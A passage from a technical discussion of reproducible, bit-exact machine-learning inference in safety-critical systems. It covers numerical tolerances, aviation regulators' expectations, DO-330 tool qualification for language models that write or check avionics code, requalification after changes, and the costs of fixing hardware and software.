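Engineers could instead accept small numerical differences and check that they stay within a limit. Let ε be the largest difference between a network's score in the test setup and its score in service, for any image. The tug's decision can then change only if the score is within ε of 0.5, so

failure probability in service ≤ failure probability in the test + P(score within ε of 0.5)

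The same reasoning applies to the pressure at which the gauge reader triggers a shutdown. If one demand in 10,000 produces a reading that close to the trigger point, rounding can add at most 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability. That is about 6% of the sensor's share of the SIL 2 budget, which is probably acceptable for the plant. For the tug, 10⁻⁴ would be 1,000 times the permitted miss rate if a single wrong decision caused a collision.

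The team also needs to justify the tolerance ε. Measurements on 20,000 images do not establish the largest difference across all possible images, and for a deep network the provable bound may be too loose to help. In that case, exact agreement can be easier to justify than a tolerance, because engineers can argue that both machines perform the same operations in the same order.

A tolerance also works badly for language models, where one changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

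Some claims of bitwise equality are based on agreement within a tolerance. Kızılateş describes inference on two microcontrollers as "bit-equivalent", but the evidence shows only that their predictions matched and their output scores agreed to within 0.01. That agreement is adequate for choosing among six activities, provided that few scores are close to a tie, but not for a safety check that requires the outputs of duplicate channels to match exactly.

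### Whether regulators require it

Neither EASA nor the FAA includes bit-exact inference in the main evidence it expects for machine learning. EASA's elements of AI assurance include requirements, verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control. The six model characteristics that the FAA has described to industry include sensitivity and expected error, but not bitwise reproducibility. Regulators in other industries may differ.

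Aviation authorities have already relaxed their definition of determinism for multi-core processors because, according to Rapita Systems, these processors cannot meet the definition in DO-178C.

Reproducibility could still save an applicant work in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, any change to the hardware or software that runs a model requires an impact analysis, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. Identical outputs on a large set of stored inputs would be good evidence for that analysis.

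### Tool qualification and language models

Determinism has a longer history in the rules for software tools, which now matter for language models that write or check code. DO-330, whose European edition is ED-215, explains how to qualify a tool, meaning how to justify relying on its output. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), written for the older DO-178B, gave three questions for deciding whether a tool needs this:

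- Can the tool put an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one?
- Will its output go without verification by other means?
- Does the team use the output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives?

A tool needs qualification only if all three answers are yes.

DO-178B also allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) quotes its definition of these as tools "which produce the same output for the same input data" in the same environment. The FAA considered a literal reading too restrictive and thought the test should be whether engineers could determine that the output was correct. For example, if a compiler arranges the same routines differently in memory on two runs, both versions can be acceptable. In 2018 the FAA deleted the chapter containing this interpretation, moving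 some of the order's topics to other documents and dropping others.

On the literal reading, an engineer could make a language model eligible by running it on fixed hardware with repeatable outputs. The FAA's interpretation is more sensible, because a reproducible model can generate the same faulty brake routine every time, and a model that generates ten different routines does no harm if the team reliably finds and rejects the faulty ones.

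DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on what it does and on the level of the airborne software. The table applies the criteria that Pothon (2013) describes in *DO-330/ED-215* to a language model used on Level A brake software.

| Use of the language model | Qualification |
|---|---|
| It writes code, and the team verifies the code in full by other means | None |
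| It writes code, and the team relies on it without that verification | TQL-1 |
| It checks code against a coding standard in place of a human reviewer | TQL-5 |
| It does that check, and the team also drops a different verification step because of it | TQL-4 |
| It comments on code that people review in full anyway | None |

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an industry paper without official status, counts 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5. A language model cannot meet TQL-1 because nobody can trace its weights to requirements for the tool, which is much the same reason that an image network cannot meet Level A.

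Developers seldom need to qualify a development tool. Aviation projects routinely use unqualified compilers because they test the compiled program. Kornecki points out that a team has little reason to qualify a tool when verifying its output takes much less effort. EASA took the same position on AI-based tools in September 2026. Tools may need no qualification if people or other tools "fully and independently" verify their outputs, but a team that relies on an unverified output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A language model can therefore write Level A code today, as long as the code goes through every review and test that DO-178C requires. The savings are limited because most of the work at Level A is verification.

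TQL-5 looks easier to achieve for a model that checks code, because the team doesn't need to know how the model's developers built it. But the team still has to specify which errors the tool will detect and show that it detects them. If the tool must report every uninitialized variable and the model finds all 300 planted errors, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than 1% of similar errors, whereas a conventional analyser can apply a fixed rule to every variable, and engineers can inspect that rule.

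A better arrangement is to let a language model propose code and a conventional tool check it. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes this use of ESBMC, a tool that Cordeiro helped to create. The tool converts a limited number of a program's steps, together with the opposite of a required property, into a formula. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds any, they are a counterexample, which the team can give back to the language model for another attempt. If it finds none, the property holds up to that number of steps, and a technique called k-induction can sometimes extend the proof to every run of the program.

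The language model doesn't need to be reproducible here, because the safety argument depends on the checker. If the checker replaced a required verification step, the team would have to qualify it. NASA's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* describes a simulated DO-330 qualification of two sets of formal-methods tools. Dantas and colleagues still list compliance with safety standards among ESBMC's open challenges.

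According to Pothon, DO-330's advice on using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one includes ensuring that the checker covers every relevant objective and that one error cannot affect both tools. The second condition would fail if the same language model wrote both the brake code and the properties for the checker to prove. If the model misread a requirement, it could put the same mistake in both, and the proof would still succeed.

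Using one language model to check another is harder to justify. Pothon says in *Dissimilar tools* that certification authorities may disagree on whether two separately developed tools can replace one qualified tool. Language models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes, as image networks do.

### Requalifying a tool after a change

DO-330 distinguishes three cases for reusing a qualified tool. If the version, requirements, data and operating environment are all unchanged, and the new project needs the same or a lower qualification level, the team can reuse the earlier qualification. If only the environment has changed, for example to a new workstation, the team has to show that the earlier tests still represent the new environment and review its own checks of the tool. If the tool has changed, the team uses an impact analysis to determine what to verify again. Zietsman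 stresses that the applicant has to prove the earlier qualification still applies.

A self-hosted model with fixed weights can stay in the first situation for years. When its operator updates a graphics driver, identical answers to a large set of stored prompts are strong evidence that the new environment is equivalent. New weights make it a changed tool, and a team would be wise to treat a new system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) the same way. A customer of a hosted service may not be able to tell which situation applies. None of this matters if the team fully verifies every output, because the tool then doesn't need to be qualified.

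### What it costs to keep everything fixed

Fixing the software environment delays security patches until somebody has checked their effect on the outputs, which leaves known weaknesses in place. This matters even on a tug without a network connection, since an attacker may reach it through a maintenance laptop. The makers can reduce the conflict between patching and reproducibility by keeping the arithmetic libraries separate from the rest of the system, so that most patches do not touch them. After each patch, they can replay the 20,000 stored images, which takes about 33 minutes at ten a second. If any output differs, they should find the cause before releasing the patch. A serious security flaw may justify accepting a small numerical difference, because an attacker who can switch off the brake is a greater danger than a change in the last digit of a score.

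Hardware becomes obsolete too. An airliner can fly for more than 30 years, but a graphics processor may be on sale for only a few. The aircraft manufacturer can buy spares in advance, or choose integer arithmetic and simple code that give the same results on a later processor. Kızılateş suggests that matching results on different processors could reduce the need to revalidate software on the exact original hardware. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant would still need the impact analysis, including new timing tests.

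Reproducible inference can also be slower. If a network takes 70 milliseconds per image and the reproducible version takes 1.6 times as long, it needs 112 milliseconds and can no longer process ten images a second. A reproducible answer that arrives too late is worse than one that arrives on time but differs in the last digit. The slowdown is shrinking for large shared servers. Cankaya notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own reproducible software. A small network on the tug's own computer may lose no speed.

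The most serious drawback arises when the network needs to change. If the gauge reader's developers retrain it to cope with condensation, nearly every output will differ in some digits, and they cannot tell from an exact comparison with the old version whether the new one is safe. They have to repeat the 143-hour test and replace any other evidence that depends on the weights. A manager may prefer to keep a network with a known fault because its paperwork is complete. The plant can guard against this by deciding at the start which faults will require a new version and budgeting for the retests.
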